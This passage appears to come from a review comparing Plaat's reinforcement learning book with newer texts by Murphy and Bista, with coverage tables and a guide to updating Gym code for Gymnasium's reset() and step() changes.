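Two newer books cover much of what Plaat leaves out. One, *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2025), has a 26-page chapter on language models. The chapter covers human feedback, verifiable rewards and GRPO, and also how language models can write rewards or predict what an environment will do.

Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has separate chapters on human feedback and reasoning models. It often discusses rewards that fail, and uses drones in communication networks as a running example.

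| Subject | Plaat, 2023 preprint | Murphy, 2025 | Bista, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No index entry | Part of chapter 6 | Chapter 19 |
| Training models to reason | No index entry | Part of chapter 6 | Chapter 20 |
| Reward hacking or failure | No index entry | Short section in chapter 1 | Recurring theme |
| Learning from a fixed record of past actions (offline learning) | No index entry | 5 pages | Part IV |
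| Safe reinforcement learning | No index entry | No section of its own | Chapter 18 |
| Meta-learning | 28 pages | No section of its own | No chapter of its own |

Offline learning is another gap in Plaat's book. It matters in fields such as medicine, where an agent cannot safely experiment on patients but may have records of earlier treatments.

Murphy's book is much denser than Plaat's, covering tabular and deep value-based methods in 20 pages where Plaat takes 70, so a beginner would probably find it difficult. Bista's approach is closer to Plaat's, with code, exercises and sections on common mistakes. Neither book replaces Plaat's chapter on meta-learning.

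### Outdated code

The book's examples rely on Gym, a library of environments from OpenAI. OpenAI no longer develops it, and the nonprofit Farama Foundation maintains a successor, Gymnasium. Many environments, including Taxi, are still available, but changes to two basic commands break older programs.

| Command | Older Gym | Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| `reset()` | Returns the first state | Returns the first state and a set of extra information |
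| `step()` | Returns four values, including `done` | Returns five values, with `terminated` and `truncated` instead of `done` |

A line that expects four values from `step()` stops with an error. The change to `reset()` is harder to spot, because `s = env.reset()` still runs but stores a pair of values where the program expects a state. The error appears later, when the program tries to look up that pair in its table. Readers can fix both problems by changing the lines to:

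`s, info = env.reset()`

`s_next, r, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(a)`

The new names also distinguish two ways an episode can end. It *terminates* when the task itself ends, for example when the taxi delivers its passenger, and is *truncated* when it runs out of time. Suppose the last reward is −1, the estimated value of the next state is 10 and γ is 0.9. After termination there is no future reward, so the update target is −1. After truncation the taxi could have gone on, so the target should be −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A program that treats both cases as `done` can learn values that are too low for states near the time limit.
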